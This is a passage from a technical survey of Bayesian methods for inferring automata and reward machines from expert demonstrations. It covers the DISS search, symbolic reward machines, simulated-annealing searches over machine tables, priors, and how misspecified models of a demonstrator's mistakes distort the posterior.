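They compared DISS with two baselines. One went through automata in order of size and could skip any that rejected the demonstrations. The other was DISS with pivots picked uniformly at random, which removes most of the gradient's influence. DISS found automata with lower energy than either baseline in both tests, and needed fewer than six rounds in the second. The thesis reports medians of five runs. In those results, DISS typically needed 10 to 30 rounds in the first test and one or two in the second, where going through automata in order of size took 13.

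DISS's advantage in time was smaller. The first test took 542 seconds with DISS and 617 with the list, and the second took 353 seconds with DISS and 820 with the list. Planning for each new automaton took most of the time, and DISS often returned to automata it had already scored.

In both tests, the best automaton included the drying rule, and in the first it also treated lava as an irreversible failure. But both automata differed from the true task in which sequences they accepted after the agent had visited one particular tile, which is effectively a dead end on this map with 15 steps. Vazquez-Chanlatte et al. found that many automata that differ only in what they accept after that tile have exactly the same energy. They call this a fundamental limitation of demonstrations, since a learner without a strong prior or other information can't distinguish two tasks that lead to nearly the same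 behaviour.

A different prior did change the result. In *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations*, Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with tasks written as a set of small automata that must all accept. The description length is roughly the sum of the lengths of the parts, so combining separate rules adds little to it. A single automaton has to track every combination of the parts' states, which takes nine states for two independent ordering rules. With the new encoding, DISS recovered the task exactly, using a similar number of labelled paths. Because the demonstrations were the same, the extra precision must have come from the encoding, which happens to suit a task made of separate rules.

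The search looked less effective in another rerun. In *L\*LM* (2024), Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues combined DISS with a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, that read a description of the task and answered questions about whether particular sequences of colours were acceptable. Without questions, which amounts to the original method, the search didn't reach an energy as low as the true automaton's within the allowed rounds. With questions, it often did. Many of those runs found exactly the right automaton, and others found variants almost indistinguishable from it on this grid. Even when the description contained all three rules, the search needed 5 to 15 rounds of relabelling to find a good automaton.

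### Reading the visited automata as a posterior

DISS returns every automaton it has visited, and Vazquez-Chanlatte et al. count a belief over many tasks among its advantages. But the algorithm doesn't justify treating the visited automata as samples from the posterior, unlike the reward vectors from PolicyWalk.

PolicyWalk visits candidates in proportion to their posterior probability because each move is as likely to be proposed as its reverse. When the two differ, a sampler has to correct for the difference in its acceptance rule. DISS proposes new automata using a gradient, a solver and a growing list of labels, so its moves are far from symmetric, but its acceptance rule has no such correction. The falling temperature and the returns to earlier good candidates also change how often it visits each automaton. The returned set includes candidates that the search rejected and lists each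 automaton only once, so it contains no frequencies to interpret as probabilities. The thesis more accurately describes annealing as a method for heuristic optimisation.

The energies are still useful because the difference in energy between any two visited automata gives their posterior odds under the model. If only two automata were visited and one has an energy 2 lower than the other, the odds are e² to 1 in its favour, and normalising over the two gives about 88% and 12%. Those percentages assume that no other automaton has non-negligible posterior probability. If 20 unvisited automata have the same energy as the best one, its posterior probability is below 5%.

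Both kinds of omission occurred in the experiments. Vazquez-Chanlatte et al. found many automata with equal energy, and there is no reason to think the search visited all of them. In the 2024 runs without questions, the true automaton had lower energy, and therefore higher probability, than any automaton the search found. A distribution normalised over the visited automata will usually be too narrow, and the search gives no estimate of how much of the posterior it missed.

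## 2022–2024: Machines with numerical rewards

An automaton that only accepts or rejects can't express that strong coffee is worth twice as much as weak coffee, or that each stage of a long task earns a reward. Expressing this requires a reward machine with numbers on its transitions, and the learner has to infer those numbers as well as the machine's structure. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Zhou and Li, 2022) inferred the numbers for machines whose structure an engineer had already specified. Topper and colleagues (2024) inferred both together.

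### A structure with holes in it

One of Zhou and Li's test tasks is KeyCorridor, a small grid of rooms where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door, drop the key and pick up an object behind the door. An engineer can draw these stages as a reward machine fairly easily, but choosing the rewards is harder. With one plausible set of hand-picked reward values, agents had learned nothing useful after five million steps.

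Zhou and Li therefore let the engineer leave the numbers blank. The KeyCorridor machine has eight of these blanks, which they call holes. The engineer can restrict the holes with inequalities. For example, the reward for opening a door and the penalty for closing it must not have a positive sum, because the agent could then earn reward forever by opening and closing the same door. Transitions can also depend on counts, such as the number of doors opened so far. Zhou and Li call these machines "symbolic reward machines". They can express more than ordinary reward machines because a count has no upper limit.

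With the structure fixed, the unknown is a list of numbers h, much as in classical inverse reinforcement learning. The prior is uniform over all lists that satisfy the inequalities.

### Telling the expert from the learner

Computing the probability of each expert action would mean solving a planning problem for every candidate h. Zhou and Li avoid this by training an agent at the same time and testing how well the machine's rewards separate the expert's trajectories from the agent's. They model the probability that a step came from the expert as

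D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π_A(a | s)),

where π_A is the agent's current policy and f is a learned reward. This classifier works best when f(s, a) equals the logarithm of the expert's own probability of taking action a. Suppose the agent takes an action half the time. If the expert takes it 90% of the time, D is 0.9/1.4, or 0.64. If the expert takes it 10% of the time, D is 0.1/0.6, or 0.17. Once the agent imitates the expert perfectly, D is 1/2 everywhere.

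The model is hierarchical because h affects the classifier only indirectly. The hole values determine the machine's reward at each step, the machine's rewards plus random noise give f, and f determines the classification. The likelihood of h is the probability that the classifier sorts the trajectories correctly. Gradient methods can't fit h directly, because a small change in a hole can switch a transition on or off. Zhou and Li therefore represent f by a neural network and the hole values by a Gaussian distribution q. In their conference slides, Zhou and Li summarise each round of training in three steps:

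1. Train f to separate the demonstrations from the agent's trajectories.
2. Adjust q so that the machine's rewards match f.
3. Train the agent with the most probable hole values under q.

The width of the Gaussian q is a poor guide to how uncertain the rewards remain given the demonstrations. The likelihood depends on the agent's current policy, so it changes every round even though the demonstrations stay the same. The Gaussian also treats the holes as independent and has a single peak, so it can't represent a case where either of two rewards could be high but not both. The implementation multiplies the term that keeps q wide by 0.01, a weight the derivation doesn't call for. Zhou and Li use only the mean of q to train agents and don't report its variance.

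### What the engineer contributes

Zhou and Li tested the method in 2022 on three grid tasks, DoorKey, KeyCorridor and ObstructedMaze, with ten demonstrations each. In DoorKey, the agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and walks to a target. In ObstructedMaze, boxes hide the keys, and balls block the locked doors. Agents trained with two earlier methods, which learn a neural-network reward from demonstrations, earned almost nothing on any of the three tasks. Agents trained with the inferred machine reached an average return of at least 0.8 on DoorKey and KeyCorridor and at least 0.7 on ObstructedMaze, even when Zhou and Li cut the demonstrations from ten to one. Reward values learned on an 8 by 8 DoorKey grid also helped agents learn on a 16 by 16 one, and values from a two-room maze helped in a nine-room maze.

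The learned reward values clearly mattered. When Zhou and Li filled the holes at random instead, subject to the inequalities, agents learned nothing on a larger KeyCorridor grid and did much worse on the larger DoorKey grid than with the learned values. But much of the information came from the engineer's inequalities, and without them the method failed on the two harder tasks. Keeping only the inequalities that set signs (which events to reward and which to penalise) was enough to restore performance. Learning on KeyCorridor was faster than with the full set, so the other inequalities had probably excluded some good values.

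Performance also depended on the choice of structure. Zhou and Li designed three machines for ObstructedMaze, and the one that performed best in the small maze did worse than the other two in the large one. The method cannot compare them, because it assigns probability zero to every structure except the one it receives. Its success with a single demonstration is therefore evidence that a well-designed machine needs little data, but it does not show much about how far a machine can be inferred from behaviour.

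### Whole tables as hypotheses

Topper and colleagues assume much less. The learner knows only the number of machine states n and the set Γ of possible reward values, such as {0, 1}. A candidate machine M consists of two tables, one for the next machine state and one for the reward.

The likelihood is the exp(αQ) model in the candidate's product process, where uᵢ is the machine state that the candidate reaches after the recorded label history λᵢ:

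P(D | M) ∝ ∏ᵢ exp(α Q_M(sᵢ, uᵢ, aᵢ)) / Σ_b exp(α Q_M(sᵢ, uᵢ, b)), with uᵢ = δ*(u₀, λᵢ).

Changing a single transition can affect this product because it changes the Q-values and can move thousands of recorded steps to a different machine state. Knowing Γ also fixes the scale of the rewards, and the meaning of α depends on that scale.

The number of candidates grows quickly. Three machine states, four labels and two reward values give 6¹² (about 2.2 billion) possible pairs of tables. Four states, four labels and three reward values give 12¹⁶ (about 185 quadrillion). Topper and colleagues considered comparing their method with the 2017 search over specifications, but that search first has to work out which candidates are subsets of which. Millions of candidates form trillions of pairs of candidates, and they estimate that checking them all would take weeks or months.

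### A prior for machines that mostly stay put

Most events don't matter at most stages of a task. An agent that already has coffee gains nothing from a second visit to the coffee machine, so that label should leave the machine state unchanged and earn no reward. Topper and colleagues started with a uniform prior but found it more useful to favour such entries. Their prior gives each transition probability p_t of staying in the same state and each reward probability p_r of being zero, and divides the remainder equally among the alternatives. If c transitions change the machine state and k rewards differ from zero, then

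P(M) ∝ A^c · B^k, with A = (1 − p_t) / ((n − 1) p_t) and B = (1 − p_r) / ((G − 1) p_r),

where G is the number of possible reward values.

In the experiments, p_t is 3/5 and p_r is 3/4. With three states, each of the two other next states has probability 1/5, a third of the probability of staying in the same state. With two reward values, the non-zero reward has probability 1/4, a third of the probability of a zero reward. Each state change or non-zero reward therefore divides the probability by 3. With four states and the rewards 0, 1 and 2, a state change divides it by 4.5 and a non-zero reward by 6.

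In the version of the coffee task where stepping on a decoration ends the episode without reward, the machine has four transitions that change the state: getting coffee, then reaching the office, and stepping on a decoration before or after getting the coffee. It also has one non-zero reward. A machine that ignores decorations has two fewer transitions, which makes its prior probability nine times as high. A few clear detours around decorations in the demonstrations would normally be enough to outweigh this.

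### Annealing with shrinking changes

Like the automaton search of 2021, the method uses simulated annealing with a falling temperature T. The search works as follows:

1. Start from random tables.
2. Give each entry a probability p of changing to a new random value, with at least one change in total. Draw again if some machine state becomes unreachable or all rewards are zero.
3. Plan for the new machine M′ and compute its likelihood.
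4. Move to M′ with probability min(1, (P(D | M′)/P(D | M))^(1/T) · P(M′)/P(M)).
5. Every few steps, lower T and p.

Topper and colleagues first tried changing one entry at a time, but the search got stuck because escaping a poor machine often requires several changes at once. In the recharge task described below, the probability p of changing each entry starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/16, so the search changes about twelve of the 24 entries per step at first and one or two at the end.

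The acceptance rule applies the temperature only to the likelihood, whereas standard annealing would also apply it to the prior. All the experiments set α to 50, at which small differences in value produce enormous likelihood ratios, so the search can move only at a high temperature. At T = 200, standard annealing would shrink a prior ratio of 3 to 3^(1/200), or about 1.0055, and the prior would barely affect the search. The modified rule keeps the ratio at 3. At the very high temperatures at the start, the likelihood has little effect, and the search moves among machines that are plausible under the prior.

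### Three gridworlds

The 2024 experiments used three tasks in small worlds. The first is the recharging task from the 2017 paper on specifications, in which a robot has to avoid lava and, if it gets wet, dry off before recharging. The second is the coffee task with decorations, in which the agent slips sideways on one move in ten. The third has one coffee machine for strong coffee, which gives a reward of 2 on delivery, and another for weak coffee, which gives 1. Topper and colleagues ran the search three times per task, kept the reward machine with the highest score, and trained an agent on it. They then measured the agent's and the expert's average true reward per episode over 100 episodes.

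| | Recharge | Coffee | Strong and weak coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine states (given) | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Demonstrations × steps | 1,000 × 25 | 100 × 100 | 300 × 100 |
| Search steps per run | 2,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Final temperature | 200 | 300 | 50 |
| Expert's average reward | 1.0 | 0.55 | 1.37 |
| Learner's average reward | 1.0 | 0.68 | 2.0 |
| Errors in the inferred machine | Rewards recharging while wet | None | One wrong transition |

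The learner can beat the expert because the expert makes mistakes, while the learner fully optimises the inferred reward. On the coffee task the gap is 0.13, about 1.9 standard errors with 100 episodes each, so it is weak evidence on its own. The inferred machine is stronger evidence because it exactly matches the true one, even though the search tried only a tiny fraction of the candidates.

The recharge result shows why reward is a poor measure of inference. The learner scored a perfect 1.0 with a machine that lacks the drying rule, which the 2017 experiment was designed to convey. Topper and colleagues explain that the expert rarely got wet, so the demonstrations contained little evidence about the rule, and that the learner didn't need it because the best route in this grid has no water. On a grid where the best route crosses water, the same machine could lead an agent to recharge while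 wet.

The error in the third task is different. If an agent steps on a decoration while carrying strong coffee, the true machine moves to its terminal state, but the inferred one moves to the state for carrying weak coffee. Both transitions have the same prior probability, and the demonstrations barely distinguish them. Suppose that delivering the strong coffee is worth 1.6 and delivering weak coffee would be worth 0.8. Stepping on the decoration then loses 1.6 under the true machine and 0.8 under the inferred one, and at α = 50 the modelled expert does it with a probability below one in 10¹⁷ either way. Unless the expert steps on a decoration while carrying strong coffee, a full posterior would give the two machines nearly equal probability. The search returned only one of them, with no indication that the other fits about as well. Topper and colleagues don't report whether their three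 runs agreed, which would have been an easy first indication of how much the demonstrations left undetermined.

### How tempering changes the answer

At the end of a run, the search returns the machine with the highest value of

P(D | M)^(1/T) · P(M),

where T is the final temperature. (The running text prints the posterior in place of the likelihood, but the pseudocode uses this version.) This is not the most probable machine given all the demonstrations. Raising the likelihood to the power 1/T divides the log-likelihood by T, which is equivalent to keeping the average evidence per step but having fewer steps. In the recharge task, 25,000 recorded steps count as 125. In the coffee task, 10,000 steps count as 33, and in the third task 30,000 count as 600.

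Alternatively, one can leave the likelihood unchanged and raise the prior to the power T, which ranks the machines in the same order. In the recharge task, each departure from the default then lowers a machine's prior weight by a factor of 3²⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁵, instead of 3.

This helps explain the missing drying rule. Each extra transition has to raise the log-likelihood by 200 × ln 3, or about 220, before it improves the score. If a machine without the rule treats a wet expert's detour to the towel as a loss of 0.2, each choice of the detour lowers that machine's log-likelihood by about 10 at α = 50. One such choice would outweigh the untempered prior penalty for an extra transition, which is ln 3 or about 1.1, but with tempering it takes about 22. A rule that affects every episode can still raise the log-likelihood enough, as the decorations in the coffee task did, but a rule that matters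 only after a rare accident may not.

Discounting the likelihood can make sense when the model of the expert is wrong, because 25,000 steps then contain less information than the formula assumes. The discount should then depend on how wrong the model is. Topper and colleagues instead chose T so that similar machines would have comparable scores and the prior would still sometimes decide between them. The spread of the distribution therefore reflects their choice. Read as a posterior, it would show far more uncertainty than the expert model implies, whereas the list of automata from the 2021 search shows too little uncertainty.

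The search could produce samples from the tempered distribution with a small change, which is to keep T and p fixed. Its moves would then be almost symmetric, like those of PolicyWalk, so it would visit machines roughly in proportion to their scores. But in the recharge task the temperature reaches its minimum only about 60 steps before the end, which is too few for useful samples.

### Counting each task once

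A posterior over reward machines should assign probabilities to tasks, but many tables can describe the same task. Swapping the names of u₁ and u₂, for example, changes the tables but not the rewards. An n-state machine has (n − 1)! versions that differ only in their state names, which is 2 for three states and 24 for five. Murjani and Patel removed such duplicates before computing exact posteriors over automata that generate observations. With two symbols and five states, this left 160,675 structures to score instead of 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million). In tests on seven standard languages, the true structure had the highest posterior probability every time. However, they observed the automaton's output directly, which is easier than inferring a machine from the behaviour of someone planning with it.

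Even after renamed copies are removed, many reward machines can represent the same task. For example, the task "earn 1 on every arrival at the charger" needs no memory, so a three-state machine can represent it with any transition table, as long as every state has the same rewards. Topper and colleagues require every state to be reachable, to stop small machines from reappearing at larger sizes, but with four labels, 486,000 tables for this task still meet that requirement. Under their prior, the task as a whole is about 2,650 times as probable as its best single table. A task that needs all three states has only two tables, so it is only twice as probable as its best one. A search for the best single table therefore penalises the task without memory by a factor of about 1,300 relative to the three-state task, although a prior for simple machines should favour it.

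Computing a full posterior is feasible for the smallest problems. If coffee, office and decoration are the only labels that matter, removing unreachable states and renamed copies leaves about 4.1 million three-state machines for the coffee task. A computer that could plan for a thousand machines per second would score them all in a little over an hour, and could then add up the probabilities of machines that represent the same task. With four labels there are about 995 million machines, which would take eleven and a half days, so larger problems need a sampler.

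### When the number of states is unknown

Topper and colleagues name the fixed number of states as a limitation and suggest reversible-jump sampling, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that can add and remove parameters. To add a third state to a two-state machine with four labels and two rewards, the sampler has to fill a new row in one of 6⁴ = 1,296 ways. Removing the state requires no such choice. The acceptance rule has to correct for this difference, or the sampler would visit machines of different sizes in the wrong proportions.

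*Probabilistic Deterministic Infinite Automata* (Pfau, Bartlett and Wood, 2010) does not fix the number of states in advance. It models text with automata that have infinitely many possible states, of which a finite text uses only finitely many. Under its prior, a symbol that leads to a certain state from several states probably leads there from others too. In a version with three states, suppose that "coffee" leads to u₁ from two of them. If all next states are equally likely before any transitions are known and the prior has strength 1, the third transition also leads to u₁ with probability (1/3 + 2)/(1 + 2), or about 78%. On data from three artificial grammars with up to seven states, the average number of states in the posterior approached the true number as the data grew.

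Two features of this approach need changing for reward machines. First, reusing destination states doesn't suit irrelevant labels, which should leave the machine in its current state and so lead to a different state from each row. The self-transition prior of Topper and colleagues suits these labels better, and one could combine it with an unlimited number of states. Second, Pfau and colleagues save work by ignoring transitions that the text never uses, because these don't affect its probability. But an expert's choices depend on routes the expert didn't take. In the two-route example, the reward at the end of the direct route determined how surprising the coffee route was, even though no demonstration took the direct route. A sampler for reward machines can therefore ignore only the entries that no behaviour in the environment could reach.

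Fixing the size or structure in advance also risks excluding the true machine, a risk Murjani and Patel measured in 2026. They turned verbal descriptions of an automaton into priors over all 229 structures with up to three states and two symbols. One partly informative description left 19 structures, which made the true one 12 times as probable before any data. This advantage mattered when data were scarce and faded as data accumulated. When a wrong description gave the true structure zero probability, its posterior probability stayed at zero however much data arrived. Mixing in even a little of the uniform prior fixed this. Zhou and Li's fixed structure and Topper and colleagues' fixed n are both priors without such a mixture.

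Allowing more states does not necessarily produce needlessly large machines. Averaging over the unknown probabilities in each state penalises size, because a larger automaton spreads its predictions over more possibilities. With little data, the method can even favour a machine that is too small. In one of Murjani and Patel's test environments, which requires memory, 7 of 12 runs favoured a memoryless model after two trajectories. After ten trajectories, only one of 48 runs across all four environments did.

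### Summaries that don't average machines

The learner can average the machines' predictions, though not the machines themselves. Pfau and colleagues did this for the text of *Alice in Wonderland*, averaging many automata's predictions for the next letter. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely letters that would be as hard to predict. It was 5.46 for the single best automaton and 5.13 with averaging, where lower is better. On a sequence of mouse DNA, both scored 3.72, so averaging doesn't always help.

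With reward machines, it is natural to predict the reward after a particular history. For example, the posterior probability that recharging while wet earns nothing is the total probability of all machines in which it earns nothing. This number doesn't depend on how the states are named or how many there are. The prediction can also differ from that of the most probable machine. If that machine has probability 0.4 and rewards recharging while wet, but two others with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25 don't, the probability that it earns nothing is 0.6, which favours drying off first. If the combined machine stays small enough, an agent can act on all three by running them side by side and weighting their rewards, as Shah and colleagues did with formulas in 2019.

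### Work since 2024

No later paper appears to have computed such a posterior from behaviour alone. In their 2026 review of Bayesian work on automata, Murjani and Patel cite Topper and colleagues for inferring reward machines from expert behaviour, and note that the method has no guarantee that the posterior will converge to the right machine. They consider PI-GLS, a 2026 method by Zhu and colleagues, closest in spirit to their own work. PI-GLS infers reward machines when the labels are uncertain and maintains probabilities over machine states. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* also tracks a distribution over the states of one machine, which represents uncertainty about the agent's progress through a task whose rules are fixed.

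Research on learning from behaviour has meanwhile moved away from priors. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) infers machines without access to rewards or machine states, and Shehab and colleagues (2026) also do without labels. They identify which trajectories are sufficient to learn the machine, and an active version of their method requests extensions of trajectories to make the data more informative.

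## 2020–2024: How a demonstrator's mistakes change the posterior

Topper and colleagues set the rationality coefficient α to 50 in all their experiments, while the two-route example used 5. The value of α can determine which machine a learner infers. A learner may be given both the form and the size of the expert's noise, be given only the form, or assume a form that doesn't match the expert's mistakes.

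### Noise of known size

At the two-route fork, an expert with machine A ("reach the office") loses 0.171 in value by taking the coffee route. An expert with machine B ("coffee, then office") loses 0.729 by going direct. B's prior probability is 0.20, and its posterior depends heavily on α.

| Demonstrations | α = 1 | α = 5 | α = 50 | α equally likely to be 1 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coffee run | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.999 | 0.35 |
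| Three coffee runs | 0.45 | 0.90 | above 0.999 | 0.72 |
| Two coffee runs, one direct run | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.000000001 | 0.20 |

If α really is 50, the extreme values in that column are justified, because an expert with machine B would go direct less than once in 10¹⁵ trips. The danger is overstating α. If α is actually 5, an expert with machine B goes direct on 2.5% of trips, so the chance of at least one such slip in three trips is about 7%. After such a slip, a learner who assumes α is 50 gives the right machine a probability of about one in a billion.

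When α is large, the log-probability of a choice is roughly −α times the value that the choice loses. The posterior therefore compares the total loss under each machine. One direct run costs 0.729 under B, which is more than four coffee runs cost under A (0.684) but less than five (0.855). At α = 50, B has a probability of 0.03 after four coffee runs and one direct run, and 0.99 after a fifth coffee run. (The tempering in Topper and colleagues' search softens this, because it also divides the penalty for a slip by T.)

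More data doesn't always correct an overstated α. Suppose the expert has machine B and an α of 1, and takes the coffee route on 20 of 30 trips, a typical result for that expert. A learner who assumes the right α gives B a probability of 0.78. A learner who assumes an α of 5 gives it 0.00002, and more trips in the same proportion lower it further. At α = 5, machine B predicts a direct run on only one trip in 40, so the ten direct runs count more heavily against B than the 20 short detours count against A. Understating α is safer at this fork, because a learner who assumes 1 when the true value is 5 still approaches the right machine, but more slowly.

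### Noise of unknown size

If α is unknown, the learner can put a prior on it and average the likelihood over its possible values. With α equally likely to be 1 or 5, three coffee runs have an average likelihood of 0.616 under B and 0.061 under A. This raises B's probability from 0.20 to 0.72, which is between the posteriors for α known to be 1 and α known to be 5.

The demonstrations also provide evidence about α. After three coffee runs, the probability that α is 5 has risen to 0.60. It is 0.75 if the machine is B but only 0.22 if it is A, because an expert with machine A who fetches coffee three times in a row is probably careless. If one of the three runs is direct instead, an α of 1 becomes more likely overall, at 0.69, and the probability of B ends up almost exactly where it started. The slip mostly lowers the probability that α is 5, so it reduces the probability of B less than it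 would if α were fixed at 5.

The learner can estimate α in this way only because the size of the reward is fixed. The action probabilities depend only on αQ, and multiplying every reward by a positive constant c multiplies every Q-value by c, which has the same effect as multiplying α by c. Machine B therefore gives every demonstration the same probability with a reward of 5 and an α of 1 as with a reward of 1 and an α of 5, and no amount of data can distinguish the two cases. The learner can still infer from demonstrations that strong coffee is worth twice as much as weak coffee, because rescaling doesn't change ratios.

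Topper et al. avoid this problem by fixing both α and the set of possible rewards. For yes-or-no tasks, Vazquez-Chanlatte et al. avoid it by fixing the expert's competence and solving for the coefficient, so the learner has to judge how often the expert succeeds instead of choosing the coefficient directly.

Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner who assumes the exp(αQ) model with the wrong α still recovers a reward that ranks all policies correctly. The theorem allows every reward function, so the learner can compensate for the wrong α by rescaling the reward. In the 30-trip example, a learner who assumes an α of 5 could explain the behaviour perfectly with machine B and a reward of 0.2, but only rewards of 0 and 1 are available, so the learner infers the wrong machine. Fixing the set of rewards settles the scale, but it also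 prevents the learner from compensating for a wrong α.

### When mistakes help

Noise can also make behaviour more informative. Suppose an expert can fetch strong coffee worth 2, fetch weak coffee of unknown value, or leave without coffee, which is worth 0. An optimal expert always takes the strong coffee, whether weak coffee is worth 0, 1 or 1.9, so no number of trips can distinguish these cases. A noisy expert sometimes takes weak coffee, and how often it does so compared with leaving empty-handed shows what weak coffee is worth.

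Suppose weak coffee is in fact worth 1. The last column below gives the number of trips after which the evidence against "weak coffee is worthless" reaches 10 to 1 on average, for a learner who knows α.

| α | P(weak coffee) | Trips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 2,100 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 30 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 18 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 86 |
| 50 | 2 × 10⁻²² | more than 10²⁰ |

An expert with an α of 0.1 chooses almost at random, so each trip provides little information. An expert with an α of 50 is effectively optimal. The most informative expert in the table takes a worse option about one time in eight.

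Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested a broader version of this idea. They started from the Bellman equation for an optimal agent and changed one part at a time. Changing the maximisation gives a noisy expert, changing the transition probabilities gives one who is optimistic or overestimates their own control, and shortening the planning horizon gives a myopic one. They simulated these experts in 20 random decision processes with ten states each and computed exact posteriors over 64 possible rewards.

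When the learner used the correct model of the expert, every type of irrationality except a distorted perception of gains and losses had at least one setting that led to better inference than optimal behaviour. Moderate optimism gave the best result. Many other settings made inference worse, especially extreme ones, so the experiment shows only that mistakes can help.

The mechanism is clearer in a simulation of a driver merging into traffic, where the learner had to distinguish four possible rewards. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, all four rewards led to much the same manoeuvre, and the posterior gave the true reward a geometric mean probability of 25%, no better than a guess. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, a strong preference for speed led to overtaking off the road, and the mean probability rose to 50%.

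Chan and colleagues also prove that the gap can be as large as possible. In one family of problems with a single state and two actions, optimal behaviour gives no information about which reward is correct, while the full exp(αQ) policy identifies it exactly, however many candidates there are. But this result depends on knowing α, because the choice probabilities depend only on α times the difference between the two actions' values. If α could be any positive number, the policy would show only which action is better. In their gridworld, larger rewards had a similar effect to a larger α. With α fixed at 100, the simulated expert acted more like an optimal one when both goals were worth 4 than when both were worth 1.

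A demonstrator's mistakes could help a learner infer reward machine transitions that a careful expert never uses, such as stepping on a decoration while carrying strong coffee. The learner would need demonstrations from someone who sometimes does this, and a good estimate of how often they make such mistakes.

### Mistakes the model doesn't describe

The exp(αQ) model assumes that mistakes are rarer the more expected reward they lose. People also make mistakes through inattention, and how often they do so may depend little on how much reward is lost. Bajgar and colleagues list several alternatives, including models of an expert who acts rationally apart from occasional deviations. In a simple version, the expert picks a route at random on 5% of trips and otherwise follows the exp(αQ) model with an α of 50.

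After two coffee runs and one direct run, the model with lapses gives machine B a probability of 0.91. The plain exp(αQ) model gives it one in a billion at the same α, and 0.09 at an α of 5. Lapses make all mistakes about equally likely, so the learner in effect counts them and favors B, under which the expert made one mistake rather than two. The plain model instead adds up the value lost through mistakes, and it favors A because the single mistake under B loses more than the two under A combined. The choice of model reverses the conclusion, and three demonstrations can't show which model describes the expert correctly.

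Some mistakes are systematic. Suppose the expert has machine B but plans only three steps ahead. The reward on the coffee route arrives on step 4, so both routes look worthless to this expert, who picks one at random. With machine A, the same short-sighted expert would foresee reaching the office on the direct route but not on the coffee route, and at α = 5 would take the coffee route only about 1% of the time.

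Two coffee runs and one direct run are a typical record for the short-sighted expert with machine B. A learner who knows about the short horizon gives B a probability of 0.996, which is higher than the 0.90 that three coffee runs from a far-sighted expert would justify. A learner who assumes the standard model gives B 0.09, which is worse than ignoring the demonstrations and keeping the prior of 0.20. Estimating α doesn't solve the problem, because under the standard model an expert with machine B prefers the coffee route and an expert with machine A prefers the direct one for any positive α. An even split can therefore at best leave B tied with A, as α approaches zero.

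In simulations by Chan and colleagues in 2021, treating a systematically irrational expert as merely noisy could lead to worse inference than keeping the prior. The damage was far greater than the differences between types of expert when the learner modelled each correctly. A learner that assumed the right type of irrationality but the wrong degree often did much better than one that assumed noise, as did a learner that modelled a short planning horizon as steep discounting. All the experts were simulated, so the results don't show how large these errors are with people.

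Inferring the kind of mistake together with the machine faces an obstacle that Armstrong and Mindermann identified in 2018 and that Skalse and Abate (2024) point to in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. When a learner infers both from the same behaviour and prefers simple combinations, some degenerate combinations always fit. At the fork, for example, a short-sighted expert with machine B and an expert with machine A who chooses at random both split their trips evenly, so no number of trips can separate the two explanations.

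### What the misspecification theorems cover

Whether a wrong model of the expert does harm depends on what the learner needs from the reward. Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper considers two goals. If the learner only needs a reward with the right optimal policies, the exp(αQ) model is robust to any expert who gives every action some probability and takes the best actions most often in every state. If the learner needs the right ranking of all policies, the exp(αQ) and maximum causal entropy models are each robust only to a wrong coefficient. A model that assumes an optimal expert is not robust to any error for either goal. These results favour models of a noisy expert over models of an optimal one, even when neither is accurate.

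The 2022 analysis addresses only whether the inferred reward is exactly equivalent to the true one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how far apart the two are, on a scale where 0 means that they rank all policies identically and 1 is the greatest possible distance. They prove that an arbitrarily small error in either the discount factor or the transition probabilities can lead to a distance of at least 0.5, which they call very large.

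The argument about the discount factor uses a standard way of changing rewards without changing behaviour. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any path the additions cancel, apart from a term for the starting state, so every policy keeps its rank. If the learner assumes a discount factor γ₁ and the true one is γ₂, the cancellation leaves an extra reward of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′). Since Φ can be arbitrarily large, even a tiny difference between γ₁ and γ₂ can change how the policies rank.

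This worst case requires very large rewards, which a machine with rewards of 0 and 1 doesn't have. At the fork, with α = 5 and three coffee runs, the probability of B falls from 0.97 to 0.90 to 0.69 as the learner's assumed discount factor rises from 0.8 to 0.9 to 0.99. The posterior changes gradually because the detour reduces the return under A less when the discount factor is closer to 1. Skalse and Abate noted in 2022 that their negative results may not hold when the learner considers only a restricted set of rewards, but this helps only if the set contains the true reward.

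Another theorem from 2024 concerns small changes in the observed policy, such as errors from estimating it with limited data. Skalse and Abate show that inference withstands every change of up to size δ exactly when any two rewards that are far apart produce policies more than δ apart. They then prove that no continuous model of the expert, including exp(αQ), meets this condition for the set of all rewards. In a later, longer paper, they acknowledge that the proof relies on rewards very close to zero. For example, a reward of 0.001 for coffee and a penalty of 0.001 for it lead to nearly identical, almost random behaviour, although they rank policies in opposite orders. Restricting rewards to 0 and 1 excludes such pairs.

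But machines with fixed rewards can fail the same condition when the expert is very careful. At α = 50, the probability of taking weak coffee differs by about 2 × 10⁻²² between the policy for "weak coffee is worth 1" and the policy for "weak coffee is worth 0", which is far smaller than any realistic error in the estimated policy.

Skalse and Abate prove all these results for Markovian rewards and mostly for unlimited data, and they leave non-Markovian dynamics and finite data to future work. Chan and colleagues' two propositions also concern Markovian rewards. Part of the theory still applies to reward machines if a learner runs a finite set of candidate machines side by side. The combined machine state includes the state of every candidate, so each candidate is an ordinary Markovian reward on one shared product process, and the theorems that hold for any restricted set of rewards apply.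 The results about discount factors and transition probabilities don't carry over this way, because they depend on changing the reward in ways that a fixed list of machines doesn't allow. The sensitivity of a given set of machines to these errors therefore has to be checked case by case.

### Following the rules inefficiently

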